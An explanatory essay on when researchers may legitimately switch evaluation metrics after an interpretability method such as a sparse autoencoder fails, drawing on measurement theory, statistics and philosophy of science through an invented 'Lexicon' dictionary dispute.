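# When is it legitimate to change the metric after an interpretability method fails?

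## What is in dispute when a metric is changed

Interpretability research studies what goes on inside neural networks. Developers design the training of a large language model, but not the steps by which the trained model answers a question. An interpretability method is a procedure for showing what a network represents or how it computes its output. To judge a method, researchers need a metric, which is a procedure and a score that stand for the quality they care about. That quality, such as how well a method reveals a model's concepts, is called the construct, and nobody observes it directly.

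When a method scores badly, its defenders often reply that the metric measured the wrong thing. Sometimes they are right, because early metrics in a young field tend to be poor and the field must be able to replace them. But anyone whose reputation is tied to a failed method can give the same reply. A metric switch is the replacement of the metric used to judge a method while the claim about the method is maintained. It becomes goalpost moving when it protects the claim from a bad result without a reason that would still hold if the result had been good.

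### Reading and changing a model's activations

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each layer, it computes a long list of numbers, called activations, for every token. One can picture this list as an arrow in a space with thousands of dimensions. Much interpretability work rests on the hypothesis that concepts correspond to directions in this space, so that text about dogs pushes the activations in a particular direction. In *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, a review of the field, Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025) find good support for the weak version of this hypothesis, that some concepts correspond to directions, and counterexamples to the strong version, that all concepts do.

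A linear probe is the simplest way to look for a concept. To look for the concept "happy tweet", a researcher labels tweets as happy or not, runs them through the model and records the activations at some layer. In the set-up that *Probing the Probes* (2025) describes, the researcher then fits a direction $v$ and a constant $b$ so that $v \cdot z + b$ is positive when the activations $z$ belong to an example with the concept, and negative otherwise. The probe can then classify new tweets from their activations alone. Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, used such classifiers to compare layers and found that classes were easier to separate in deeper layers. A successful probe shows that the activations contain information about the concept, but the model may not use that information, as Sharkey and colleagues point out.

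Probing requires somebody to name the concept first. The obvious way round this would be to inspect the model's neurons one at a time, but single neurons tend to respond to several unrelated things. Hence the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small two-layer network that researchers train to rewrite a model's activations. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, give the basic form:

$$h = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_E x + b_E), \qquad \hat{x} = W_D h + b_D, \qquad L = \|x-\hat{x}\|_2^2 + \lambda \|h\|_1$$

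The first layer turns the activations $x$ into a longer list $h$, whose entries are called latents, and applies a ReLU, which sets negative values to zero. The second layer rebuilds an approximation $\hat{x}$ from $h$. Training lowers a loss $L$ that combines the reconstruction error with a penalty on the total activity in $h$, which pushes most latents to zero. The design assumes that any one sentence involves only a few of the concepts a model can represent. If the network has to rebuild the activations from a few active latents out of many, the latents may come to match concepts.

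Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, trained SAEs with up to 34 million latents on Anthropic's commercial model Claude 3 Sonnet. On average, fewer than 300 latents were active on a token. One latent responded to mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge, and more weakly to similar bridges and monuments.

A latent comes without a label, so researchers usually give a language model some texts that strongly activate it, ask what the texts have in common, and use the answer as the label. *Position: Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns* (Peng, Movva and colleagues, 2026) lists examples from an SAE trained on speeches in the US Congress, including "Postal Service or postal reform" and "The national debt or debt ceiling". To check a label, researchers can have a language model use it to predict which new texts will activate the latent.

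Steering means changing the activations instead of reading them. Neuronpedia, a website for exploring latents, defines it in its documentation (*Steering*) as adding a feature or a vector to the activations while the model writes. The best-known case is *Golden Gate Claude*, a public demonstration in which Anthropic turned up the latent for the Golden Gate Bridge. When asked how to spend ten dollars, the model recommended driving across the bridge and paying the toll. Anthropic produced this behavior without retraining the model or adding an instruction to the prompt.

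### Why every score is a stand-in

An SAE can't be scored the way a spam filter can, against examples that people have labelled, because nobody can label the concepts inside a language model. As Chanin (2026) puts it in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, the model's "true features" are unknown, so there is no direct way to tell how well an SAE has learned them. The gap is partly conceptual. Sharkey and colleagues report that the field has no satisfying formal definition of a feature. In a 2025 research update, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues from Google DeepMind's interpretability team wrote that it was unclear to them whether "true concepts" exist in a model at all.

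Researchers therefore fall back on proxy metrics, which are easy to compute and which they assume track the goal. For SAEs, the usual proxy is reconstruction error at a given level of sparsity. Templeton and colleagues had no gold standard for the quality of a dictionary. They found that a low training loss tended to go with interpretable latents, but called the loss an imperfect metric.

An SAE can score well on the proxy without serving the goal. Karvonen and colleagues imagine an SAE of unlimited width that activates one latent per input. It could reconstruct everything perfectly but would teach us nothing, since it would amount to a lookup table. They also describe a more ordinary failure called feature absorption. Because every pig is a mammal, an SAE with a "pig" latent and a "mammal" latent activates both for a pig and incurs the sparsity penalty twice. If the "mammal" latent instead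 fires for all mammals except pigs, the SAE incurs the penalty only once. The sparsity score improves, but the "mammal" latent now misses pigs, which nobody would expect from its label.

One response is to add metrics. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour et al., 2024) proposed scores for whether latents recover concepts that researchers had hypothesised, whether explanations fit the activation patterns, and whether a latent's downstream effects are sparse. SAEBench has eight metrics. In the post that announced it, Karvonen and colleagues conceded that "we don't know how to measure how good an SAE is" and argued for a range of measurements in the absence of an ideal one. That seems sensible, but it also means that a researcher whose method does badly on one of the eight metrics can cite the other seven.

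Another response is to test whether the method is useful for a downstream task. Smith and colleagues use this term for a task that can be described without mentioning interpretability, such as flagging users' requests for help with something harmful. The method is compared with a baseline, a simpler or standard method that it has to match or beat. For flagging requests, the natural baseline is a linear probe. The score measures performance on that task directly, but claims about a method are nearly always wider than one task, so the score is again a proxy for something nobody has observed.

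Artificial models are an exception because their correct answers are known. Chanin tests SAE metrics on synthetic activations built from 16,384 known directions, and Sharkey and colleagues describe networks whose weights implement a program that a human wrote. But we can't check in the same way whether a metric that works on these models also works on a commercial language model. Measurement theorists use the term "construct validity" for how far evidence and theory support reading a score as a measure of the construct, and in interpretability this is usually open to argument.

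### An invented dispute

In an invented example, a team publishes a method called Lexicon, which produces a dictionary of 50,000 entries for a language model, each a labeled direction in the model's activation space. The team claims that Lexicon finds the concepts the model uses. A second group picks one concept, requests for medical advice, and marks 2,000 messages by whether they contain such a request. The group trains a linear probe on half of the messages and uses the same half to pick the single Lexicon entry that best separates messages with a request from those without. On the other half, the probe is right 96% of the time and the Lexicon entry 81%. The Lexicon team replies that detection was the wrong test.

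The team may well have a point. The probe was trained on a thousand labelled answers and could search every direction for the best one, whereas Lexicon's entries existed before anyone mentioned medical advice. A more serious possibility is that the model has no single concept of medical advice. It might represent symptoms, doses and worry separately, in which case the probe blends them, while Lexicon has three accurate entries and none for the blend. Lexicon would then have lost because it described the model correctly. Smith and colleagues met the same ambiguity when SAEs lost to a linear probe at detecting harmful intent. They wrote that the model may not represent harmful intent as a fundamental concept, so that the SAE is working as intended, or that the concept may be there and the SAE is bad at learning it, but their experiment did not distinguish between these explanations.

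Critics can point to the team's claim that Lexicon finds the concepts the model uses. The probe shows that the activations carry information about medical advice, but the dictionary has no good entry for it. If this doesn't count against the claim, it is hard to say what would. Had Lexicon scored 97%, the team would probably have reported the figure in its abstract rather than dismissing detection tests as invalid. The explanation about symptoms, doses and worry would help the team's case, but only if someone tests it. A probe that uses those three entries together should close much of the gap, and the explanation is doubtful if it doesn't. Until someone runs that test, the team has offered a possible explanation without evidence for it.

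A team's sincerity doesn't settle whether its change of metric is legitimate. The statisticians Andrew Gelman and Eric Loken explain why, for a related case, in *The garden of forking paths* (2013). They write $T(y;\phi)$ for a test $T$ on data $y$, where $\phi$ stands for all the choices in the analysis. A researcher can fix $\phi$ in advance, which is safe, or try many versions of $\phi$ and report the best, which is fishing. In between is $T(y;\phi(y))$, where the researcher runs a single analysis but would have run another, equally reasonable one if the data had come out differently. Gelman and Loken think this is what usually happens. Researchers who hear the criticism take it as an accusation of fishing and truthfully deny it, but their choice of analysis still depended on the data.

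Put the outcome of the contest for $y$ and the choice of which metric counts for $\phi$, and the Lexicon team is in the same position. Its members need not have hunted for a flattering score. They looked at one result, thought about it, and found honest reasons why detection is a poor test. With a better result the same people might have found honest reasons why it is a good one. Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn (2011), in *False-Positive Psychology*, trace this sort of flexibility to ambiguity about the right decision combined with a desire for a particular finding, and explicitly not to malice. Gelman returned to the theme in a blog post about the fall of a prominent food researcher, *People are missing the point on Wansink* (2018), where he called researchers fooling themselves a bigger problem than overt manipulation. (Bad faith settles nothing either. A cynical team, casting about for an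 excuse, can hit on a real defect in the test.)

### Four changes that look alike

"Detection was the wrong test" is vague. The team might do any of four things next, with very different consequences for the 81%.

The team might propose *a new metric for the same claim*. It still says that Lexicon finds the concepts the model uses, but now wants to judge this by steering, which means turning up an entry and checking whether the output changes as the label predicts. This is a metric switch in the strict sense. The team is asking everyone to disregard the bad result, so it should explain what the detection test gets wrong. Accepting that explanation also means disregarding any comparisons of the same kind that Lexicon won in the past.

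Or the team might make *a narrower claim*, that Lexicon finds concepts nobody had thought to look for. The 81% result then stands, but it concerns something the team no longer promises. Peng and colleagues make a similar argument about SAEs. They observe that in the tasks where SAEs lost to baselines, the concept was an input that the researcher knew beforehand ("Does this text mention dogs?"). In the tasks where SAEs did well, the concept was an output (which concepts predict whether readers engage with a headline?). They accept that SAEs may be less effective for acting on known concepts and defend them as tools for discovering unknown ones. Narrowing the claim is respectable as long as the team drops the broad claim and tests the narrow one in ways it could fail. Those tests also need new baselines. A linear probe cannot discover concepts, but asking a language model to read the headlines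 and suggest some might be a strong baseline.

*A new goal* is a bigger step. The team stops asking what concepts the model has and asks whether Lexicon helps people do something, such as find faults in a dataset. Smith and colleagues were doubtful about "true concepts", so they asked whether SAEs were useful instead. But they chose this goal before running their experiment, and they picked a task that SAEs could fail at and did. Changing the goal after a failed test can also be reasonable, but success at the new goal doesn't support the old claim, which the failed test still counts against.

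Finally, the team might bring *an improved method under the old metric*. For example, it might train Lexicon 2 on medical conversations and run the same detection test. By trying again, the team accepts the test. When Smith and colleagues suspected that their SAEs had seen too little chat data, they trained them further on it and repeated the comparison. The extra training closed only about half the gap to the probe. A team that tries enough versions on the same thousand messages will eventually get a good score by luck, so it ought to test each new version on new messages.

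In practice people move between these. A team defends the narrow claim when critics press it, then says again in the abstract of its next paper that Lexicon finds the concepts the model uses. The way to tell which one a team is doing is to write down the original claim and check whether the team still asserts it. If it does, but now wants to judge that claim by a different score, it has switched metrics, whatever it calls the change.

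### Critics choose metrics too

The second group also made defensible choices, and each of them favours the probe. It picked a topic with plenty of labelled messages, allowed Lexicon one entry when it could have allowed twenty, and did not adapt Lexicon to conversations.

*Replicator degrees of freedom allow publication of misleading failures to replicate* (Bryan, Yeager and O'Brien, 2019) calls the motivated version of this "null hacking", meaning the pursuit of null results by people who repeat other people's experiments, and argues that journals and colleagues reward such results. Its main case is a finding by Bryan and others that asking people about "being a voter", rather than "voting", raised turnout. Sceptics repeated the experiment during primary elections, most of them uncompetitive, and found no effect. The original researchers objected that the setting was wrong, which looked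 to the sceptics like an excuse. The sceptics then ran a second test around more prominent elections and again reported no effect. Bryan and colleagues reanalysed those data, restricted them to people reached on the day before the election, and found the effect under many of the most obvious analyses. They say that they are not impartial. Their restriction does bring the data closer to the original design, but they chose it after seeing a result they disliked, so they too can be asked whether they picked the analysis to get the result they wanted.

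Sharkey and colleagues ask for fair comparisons with relevant baselines on real tasks that nobody has cherry-picked. A method's critics can cherry-pick as easily as its inventors, and some critics report choices that biased their own comparisons. Smith and colleagues used SAEs to find accidental formatting differences between their harmful and harmless prompts, then removed those differences before comparing SAEs with a linear probe. They note that this put SAEs at a slight disadvantage, because without the clean-up the probe might have learned the formatting instead of the harmful intent.

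## How measurement theory judges a metric

Each side in the Lexicon dispute picked a metric that suited it, so both metrics need judging. Psychologists have worked on this problem since the 1950s, because nobody can observe anxiety or intelligence directly, just as nobody can directly observe a model's concepts. Their theory can't decide a dispute without data, but it makes clear what someone who calls a metric invalid would have to show.

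### Tying a construct to observations

Some tests have an obvious standard of success. An employer who picks machine operators with a dexterity test only has to check whether high scorers later operate the machines well. *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (Cronbach and Meehl, 1955) deals with tests that have no such standard. Its hypothetical example is a test whose scores correlate 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they hear they have failed an exam. That correlation needs no interpretation if the aim is only to predict sweating. But if a psychologist claims that the test measures proneness to anxiety, a colleague can suggest that it measures academic ambition instead, and then further data become relevant. A correlation between scores and other people's ratings of tenseness would fit anxiety. If scores were almost unrelated to social class or career aims, ambition would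 be an unlikely explanation.

On this view, a construct gets its meaning from the laws that connect it to other constructs and to things people can observe. Cronbach and Meehl call this system of laws a nomological network. For Lexicon, the laws might be these. If the dictionary has an entry for a concept the model uses, the entry should activate on texts that involve the concept and not on texts that only resemble them. Amplifying the entry should shift the output towards the concept. Removing it should impair the model's handling of that concept and nothing else, and a second training run should produce the entry again.

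Mechanistic Validity's *Case Study*, an undated web page that grades SAE latents against criteria of this kind, lists six such predictions and rates the evidence as thin. The most common evidence, that a latent activates on texts matching its label, is usually circular because researchers derived the label from those same texts. They rarely check whether a "deception" latent stays inactive on sarcasm or fiction, where the prediction could easily fail.

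When a prediction fails, Cronbach and Meehl see three possible explanations: the test may not measure the construct, the theory may be wrong, or the experiment may have been a poor one. The Lexicon case adds a fourth, because the team's claim about its method may also be wrong. The 81% could mean that Lexicon misses the concept, that detection with a single entry is a bad metric, that the model has no single concept of medical advice, or that somebody labelled the messages carelessly. Cronbach and Meehl let the researcher choose which explanation to accept. They call the choice a gamble that depends partly on "how much it is worth to the investigator's ego to salvage the test". But anybody who revises the theory or rescores the test must then gather fresh data. In the meantime, users, unlike developers, should stop relying on the test if the negative evidence is sound. So a hospital that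 wants to monitor its chatbot with Lexicon can reasonably ignore the explanation about symptoms, doses and worry until data support it, even if the team is right to pursue it.

### Two constructs and two metrics

A score depends on both what a researcher is trying to measure and how they measure it. *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix* (Campbell and Fiske, 1959) separates these influences by asking for two kinds of evidence. Convergent evidence shows that different ways of measuring the same thing agree, and discriminant evidence shows that measures of different things don't agree too much. In one of the paper's examples, from 1934, schoolchildren rated each other for courtesy and honesty, and the two sets of ratings correlated 0.74. The courtesy ratings correlated only 0.13 with a word-association test of courtesy. It therefore seems more likely that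 children gave high ratings on everything to classmates they liked than that polite children are honest.

An invented example applies the check to interpretability. Suppose researchers score 100 dictionaries on two constructs. *Coverage* is how many of the model's concepts have an entry, and *purity* is the degree to which each entry represents only one concept. The researchers measure each construct in two ways, with a language-model judge and by steering. For coverage, the judge compares the labels with a list of expected concepts. For purity, it checks whether the texts that activate an entry share one theme. With steering, the researchers measure coverage by counting the expected concepts that some entry can bring into the output, and purity by looking for side effects. The table gives the correlations across the 100 dictionaries, with reliabilities in parentheses. A reliability is the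 correlation between a score and a repeat of the same measurement.

| | Coverage, judge | Purity, judge | Coverage, steering | Purity, steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage, judge | (0.90) | | | |
| Purity, judge | 0.75 | (0.85) | | |
| Coverage, steering | 0.40 | 0.33 | (0.70) | |
| Purity, steering | 0.25 | 0.28 | 0.55 | (0.65) |

The two coverage scores correlate at 0.40 and the two purity scores at 0.28. With 100 dictionaries, both figures are clearly above zero, so there is some convergence. Campbell and Fiske next require each figure to exceed the correlations between scores that share neither construct nor metric, here 0.33 and 0.25. Coverage passes, but purity fails because the judge's purity score correlates more strongly with steering's coverage score (0.33) than with its purity score (0.28). They would also like each figure to exceed the correlations between different constructs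 under the same metric, but both are well below these, which are 0.75 for the judge and 0.55 for steering. A high purity score from the judge therefore mostly shows that the judge rates the dictionary highly in general. Campbell and Fiske have a further requirement, about the pattern of correlations among constructs, but it needs at least three constructs and so can't be applied here.

Suppose that a team's dictionary gets a poor coverage score from the judge, and the team switches to steering. Since the two scores share only 16% of their variance (the square of their 0.40 correlation), a much better steering score would be unsurprising and wouldn't show which score was closer to the truth. Campbell and Fiske list three possibilities when metrics fail to converge: both may be inadequate, one may measure something else, or the construct may not be a single thing. In the last case, replacing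 "coverage" with two narrower constructs would reflect a legitimate discovery.

The metrics also have to differ enough for their agreement to be evidence of validity. Campbell and Fiske place reliability and validity on one continuum, where reliability is agreement between very similar ways of measuring and validity is agreement between very different ones. Agreement between two prompts for the same language-model judge is much closer to the reliability end, no matter how many benchmarks use them.

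### The limit that noise sets

A metric that gives a different answer each time can't track anything well. Psychologists have had a formula for this since Charles Spearman's work in 1904. Write a score as $X = T + E$, where $T$ is the stable part and $E$ is random error unrelated to anything else. Reliability is the stable share of the variance, $\rho = \mathrm{Var}(T)/\mathrm{Var}(X)$. For any criterion $C$ that somebody has measured perfectly,

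$$\mathrm{corr}(X,C) = \mathrm{corr}(T,C)\,\sqrt{\rho} \;\le\; \sqrt{\rho}.$$

Measurement error increases the variance of $X$ but not its covariance with $C$. Since the correlation between $T$ and $C$ cannot exceed 1, the correlation between $X$ and $C$ cannot exceed the square root of the metric's reliability. A metric with reliability 0.81 can therefore correlate at most 0.90 with the construct, and one with reliability 0.25 at most 0.50. A metric reaches this ceiling only if the stable part of its score reflects the construct and nothing else.

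An unreliable metric can rank methods in the wrong order. If the scores follow a bell curve and the metric is otherwise perfect, a reliability of 0.25 means that two randomly chosen methods, scored once each, will be in the wrong order one time in three. At a reliability of 0.81, this happens about one time in seven. Averaging nine independent runs raises a reliability of 0.25 to 0.75.

Reliability also depends on which methods are compared. Suppose the random error has a variance of 1. Among dictionaries of very mixed quality, the true scores might have a variance of 9, which gives a reliability of 0.90. Among the handful of leading dictionaries that papers actually compare, the variance might be only 1, which lowers the same metric's reliability to 0.50. Researchers should therefore ask whether SAE benchmarks are reliable, as the title of Chanin's paper does, before arguing about what the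 scores mean.

Noise doesn't excuse every bad result, though. The word-association test of courtesy had a reliability of 0.28, against 0.82 for the children's ratings. The ceiling on the correlation between two noisy measures is the square root of the product of their reliabilities, which is about 0.48 here. Dividing the observed correlation of 0.13 by 0.48 gives roughly 0.27, so the two measures would have agreed poorly even without noise. A team that blames a bad result on an unreliable metric can do the same calculation. High reliability isn't enough either. Counting the entries in a dictionary gives the same score every time, but that score indicates almost nothing about the dictionary's quality.

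### Valid as an argument or valid as an instrument

Psychologists disagree about what validity is a property of. In *An Argument-based Approach to Validation*, Kane (1990) treats it as a property of an interpretation of a score. An interpretation is valid to the extent that the argument from the score to the conclusion is plausible. Kane recommends that researchers write out this argument with its assumptions, then look for evidence about the weakest of them. He worries that without such a list they will collect whatever evidence is convenient and seem to make fast progress without knowing whether it is in the right direction.

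On Kane's account, different claims based on the Lexicon score need different amounts of support. The claim that the best entry sorts these messages with 81% accuracy needs little argument. To conclude that Lexicon has no good entry for medical advice, the critics must assume that the model has such a concept and that it is fair to allow Lexicon only one entry for it. To conclude that Lexicon doesn't find the concepts the model uses, they must also assume that medical advice is typical of those concepts. A team that rejects the test has to say which of these assumptions is false and give evidence that it is.

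Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden's *The concept of validity* holds that a test is valid for measuring an attribute if the attribute exists and variations in it cause variations in the scores, regardless of how persuasively anyone argues for the test. Smith and colleagues suspected that there might be no fact about which concepts a model has. If so, no score measures how well a dictionary finds them, and Lexicon's good results are as uninformative as its bad ones. If there is such a fact, researchers can test for the causal link. They could corrupt known shares of a dictionary's entries and check that the score falls as the share increases. They could also lengthen the messages without changing the dictionary and check that the score stays the same.

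*The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2026) treats the two accounts as complementary, with the causal account defining validity and Kane's explaining how to establish it. That seems right, but the accounts can lead to different results in a dispute. Under Kane's account, a team can defend a score by interpreting it more modestly. Under the causal account, the more modest interpretation concerns a different attribute, which needs its own causal evidence. The causal account therefore protects better against a team that is merely good at arguing. It is also harder to apply, because outside artificial models nobody can be sure of varying a dictionary's quality without varying something else.

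### The experimenter's regress

Corrupting a dictionary to test a metric makes sense only if the dictionary was good to begin with. The problem is circular, because researchers need a good metric to find out whether a method works, and the natural way to test a metric is to try it on a method that works. If SAEs score highly on a metric, supporters can take this as evidence for SAEs, and sceptics can take it as evidence that the metric is too easy.

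The sociologist Harry Collins described the same circle in physics in *Changing Order* (1985) and called it the experimenter's regress. In 1969 the physicist Joseph Weber reported that heavy aluminium bars in Maryland and near Chicago had vibrated at the same moments, which he attributed to gravitational waves. Other groups built bars and found nothing, which could mean either that their detectors were worse than Weber's or that there was nothing to find. To judge the detectors, the physicists had to know whether there were waves to register, but they needed a good detector to learn that. Collins argued that experiments alone could not break the circle, and that the physicists closed the dispute partly by social means, as they settled whose work counted as competent.

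The philosopher and physicist Allan Franklin argued in *How to Avoid the Experimenters' Regress* (1994) that calibration breaks the circle. An experimenter can feed the detector an artificial signal of known strength and see whether it registers. Weber's critics put pulses of known energy into their bars, and their analysis detected them far better than Weber's did. Weber replied that real waves might have a different shape, one that suited his analysis. But some critics had also run his analysis on their own recordings and still found nothing. Weber had also reported simultaneous signals in his own bar and another group's, but because of a mix-up over time zones the recordings were about four hours apart, so the coincidences could not have been real. Franklin concluded that physicists rejected the discovery for good reasons.

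Collins objected that calibration assumes the artificial signal acts on the detector as the real one would. This is a modest assumption for a metal bar, because physicists understand how a bar responds to a small push, but a large one in interpretability. The field's closest equivalents to known signals are Chanin's synthetic activations and networks that implement a human-written program. Synthetic activations of this kind are constructed by assuming that concepts are directions. If a commercial language model stores some concepts in another way, a metric could pass this calibration and still give misleading results.

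Calibration is therefore better at exposing bad metrics than at certifying good ones. When a metric misses planted concepts in an easy artificial case, its defenders have to explain why it would do better in a harder one. If they have an explanation, as Weber did, they should be able to plant concepts of the right kind and show that the metric finds them.

Cronbach and Meehl use the thermometer to describe a slower way to justify a metric. People first judged by feel that some things were hotter than others. The height of a mercury column roughly matched those judgements, and observers agreed more about the column than about what they felt. The column also revealed regularities, such as a nearly constant melting point for samples of the same material. Later, the kinetic theory of heat explained why mercury expands. By then, nobody would have rejected a thermometer reading because the water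 felt warmer. This process required only a rough metric that everybody accepted, followed by improvements that people could recognise without first agreeing on what heat was. Interpretability also has rough starting points, such as people's judgement that a latent's texts have something in common. It doesn't yet have many regularities like the constant melting points, or any theory comparable to the kinetic theory.

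### Benchmarks and mechanisms

Machine-learning researchers who borrow measurement theory from psychology are adopting a standard that psychologists themselves often fail to meet. Schimmack argues in *The Validation Crisis in Psychology* that few psychologists have tested their measures against a nomological network, as Cronbach and Meehl recommended, and that the validity of many popular measures is therefore unknown.

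Freiesleben and Zezulka apply Kane's version of validity theory to benchmarks. They write $M(F) \wedge A \rightarrow I$, meaning that the scores $M$ of a set of models $F$ support an inference $I$ only together with assumptions $A$. Researchers should state the inference, list the assumptions it needs, collect evidence for and against them, and narrow the inference to what the evidence supports.

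Freiesleben and Zezulka's main example is ImageNet, a contest in which models sort photographs into 1,000 classes. They ask whether a lower error rate on ImageNet means progress on image classification in general. When other researchers rebuilt the test set by the original procedure, models did about 11% to 14% worse on it but kept their ranking. Rankings also held up on other collections of images, while absolute scores often dropped sharply. The scoring rule was odd too. A model could offer five guesses per photograph, so for a picture of a miniature schnauzer the list "miniature schnauzer, tiger, pirate, shovel, fan" counted as correct, while a list with two other breeds of schnauzer and an Irish terrier counted as an error. Freiesleben and Zezulka conclude that ImageNet supports claims about which models are better, but not about how often they will be wrong elsewhere. They reach this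 narrower claim by identifying which assumption failed and the evidence against it. A team that narrows its claim after a bad result could be asked to do the same.

Their other example is a prediction challenge with poor results. In 2017 researchers submitted 160 models to predict how the lives of 15-year-olds would turn out, using survey data on more than 4,200 families. On a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than guessing the average, the best score was 0.23 for material hardship and 0.19 for school grades. Concluding from these scores that life outcomes are unpredictable requires evidence that the models were varied enough, the sample was large enough and the survey measured the features that matter. Similarly, a run of poor results for SAEs counts against the SAEs that people tested, but it counts against dictionaries in general only if those SAEs were varied and had suitable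 training data.

Comparing two methods also requires checking that their scores estimate quantities that can be meaningfully compared. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026), which is about tests that try to provoke AI systems into bad behavior, gives the example of a hypothetical trial that compares three-year survival under an old treatment with two-year survival under a new one. Adding patients would not fix that flaw. The probe's 96% and Lexicon's 81% are better matched than that, but only the probe was fitted to the task. The comparison is fair for a hospital that wants whichever detector works better. It is less informative about which method describes the model more accurately.

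*Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) starts from a "Principle 0", that any inference about a mechanism inside a network depends on how researchers measured it. One example is activation patching, in which researchers copy activations from one run of a model into another to see which parts matter. The results can change with how researchers corrupt the input and which metric they use to score the effect. Hu and colleagues infer that the choice of measurement is part of the evidence for an interpretation, so researchers should ask how much of the interpretation depends on that choice. This warning is sound, but it doesn't help anyone choose between two metrics that give conflicting results, and a team could quote it against any result it disliked.

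The five principles that follow are more useful for that, because they match kinds of evidence to kinds of claim. Researchers should treat their unit of explanation, whether a neuron, a latent or a larger circuit, as a hypothesis. They should distinguish information a network contains from information it uses, and showing that a component matters from explaining what it does. They should then work out how the components depend on one another and check which parts of the explanation still hold when the model or training run changes. Hu and colleagues support these steps with cases from neuroscience and earlier interpretability work, but they haven't shown that following the steps leads to better conclusions.

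In the Lexicon dispute, the distinction between containing and using information favours the team, which claimed to find concepts that the model *uses*. Steering tests that claim more directly than detection does, but it also has limits. When experimenters briefly silence one brain region in zebra finches, the birds' singing breaks down at once, yet the birds recover their song after permanent damage to the same region. The sudden silencing had disturbed downstream circuits. Similarly, when researchers remove a component from a language model, later components can partly compensate for the loss. If turning up Lexicon's medical-advice entry changed the output, the team would have shown that the model responds to the entry. The team would still have to rule out other explanations before saying that the model uses the entry as a concept of medical advice.

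## Three tests for a legitimate change of metric

Suppose the Lexicon team loses on detection and then proposes to judge its dictionary by steering instead, the more direct test of its claim. Because the proposal came after the loss, readers have to decide how far to trust the new score. Three criteria can help. The team should have chosen the new metric before anyone knew its results. It should show, with an argument that doesn't depend on those results, that the metric tracks what the team says its method can do. And it should say in advance what score would count as failure, and accept that result if it comes. Each criterion gives the wrong answer in some cases, which affects how strictly to apply it.

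### Choosing before the results are in

The timing criterion guards against luck. Suppose a useless method has a 5% chance of passing any given metric. If a team tries it on $k$ metrics whose results are independent of one another, then

$$P(\text{at least one pass}) = 1 - 0.95^{k}.$$

This comes to 34% for eight metrics and 64% for twenty. If the team reports only a metric that its method passed, readers see a result that a useless method would achieve one time in twenty, even though the team would find such a result far more often by searching through several metrics.

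Real metrics overlap, which reduces the problem. If all the metrics always agreed, a useless method's chance of passing at least one would stay at 5% however many the team tried. If the scores follow a bell curve and every pair of metrics correlates at 0.5, a useless method passes at least one of eight metrics 22% of the time and at least one of twenty 34% of the time. At a correlation of 0.8, the figure for eight metrics falls to 14%. However, correlation also makes several good scores weaker evidence that a method works. A useless method would almost never pass all of eight independent metrics, but if the eight always agree, it passes all of them 5% of the time, as often as it would pass one.

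The philosopher Deborah Mayo calls this sort of problem a biasing selection effect. In *Severe Testing*, Mayo (2025) describes a researcher whose clinical trial shows no benefit, and who then searches the data for a subgroup that did better and tries other measures of benefit. She compares this to a Texas marksman who draws a circle around a cluster of bullet holes and presents it as proof of his aim. The cluster is real, but he would probably have found one somewhere even if he couldn't shoot. The Lexicon team would be doing the same if it ran eight metrics on its finished dictionary and then wrote a paper about steering.

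Being able to guess the results is nearly as bad as knowing them. If the team has spent months turning entries up and down, it has a fair idea of how a steering test will go, even if nobody has calculated a score. The team could address this by running the test on a model it hasn't worked with.

A strict rule about timing would sometimes throw out good corrections. In 1919 two expeditions photographed stars near the eclipsed sun to check Einstein's prediction that the sun would bend their light by 1.75 arcseconds. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prediction versus Accommodation* (2018), each expedition produced a result that supported Einstein, but the one at Sobral in Brazil also produced a result that seemed to refute him. After seeing that result, the physicists discarded it on the grounds that the sun's heat had damaged a mirror. The philosopher Mayo considers their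 decision legitimate because they had evidence that the measurement was unreliable. Another philosopher, Hudson, argues that there were good reasons to doubt the mirror explanation, and Mayo replied that the result was suspect enough to discard anyway. They are right to argue about the mirror, because the timing of the decision doesn't settle whether it was legitimate.

### An argument that does not rest on the score

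A team can meet the timing criterion by choosing a worthless metric in advance, such as the number of entries in its dictionary. Someone therefore has to explain why the score bears on the claim, which is the question of construct validity, and the explanation can't rely on the score itself. For example, it is circular to argue that steering is a good test because Lexicon is good and does well at steering.

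This criterion comes from the philosopher Karl Popper's distrust of ad hoc rescues. In *Science*, Popper (1957) observed that admirers of a refuted theory can always save it by adding an assumption or reinterpreting it, but that doing so lowers its scientific status. He later defined an assumption as ad hoc if it is introduced to explain a particular difficulty and cannot be tested independently. A famous suspected example comes from the theory that burning substances release phlogiston. After some substances were found to gain weight as they burn, defenders proposed that phlogiston had negative weight, which conflicted with what everybody believed about substances in general. The Lexicon team would be doing something similar if it said that the human labels for medical advice were wrong and its only evidence was that Lexicon's output differed from them.

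But some rescues are excellent science. Uranus strayed from the path that Newton's laws predicted for it, given the seven known planets. Adams and Leverrier kept the laws and proposed an eighth planet. The philosopher John Worrall lists their proposal among the changes that look like success stories, since astronomers went on to find Neptune. *Popper, Refutation and 'Avoidance' of Refutation* defends the hypothesis as rational at the time, against commentators who found it suspect. Like negative weight, the eighth planet was an assumption added to save a theory, but astronomers could test it by looking for the planet.

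Imre Lakatos, a colleague of Popper's, built this difference into an account of how scientists should treat failed predictions. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imre Lakatos*, he thought a research programme has a hard core of claims that its members won't readily give up and a protective belt of further assumptions that they adjust when a prediction fails. The adjustments are progressive if they lead to new and unexpected predictions and some of these come true. They are degenerating if they lead to no new predictions, or if the new predictions fail. Lakatos's example of degeneration was Marxism, whose defenders explained after the event why the first socialist revolution had taken place in backward Russia and why living standards had risen.

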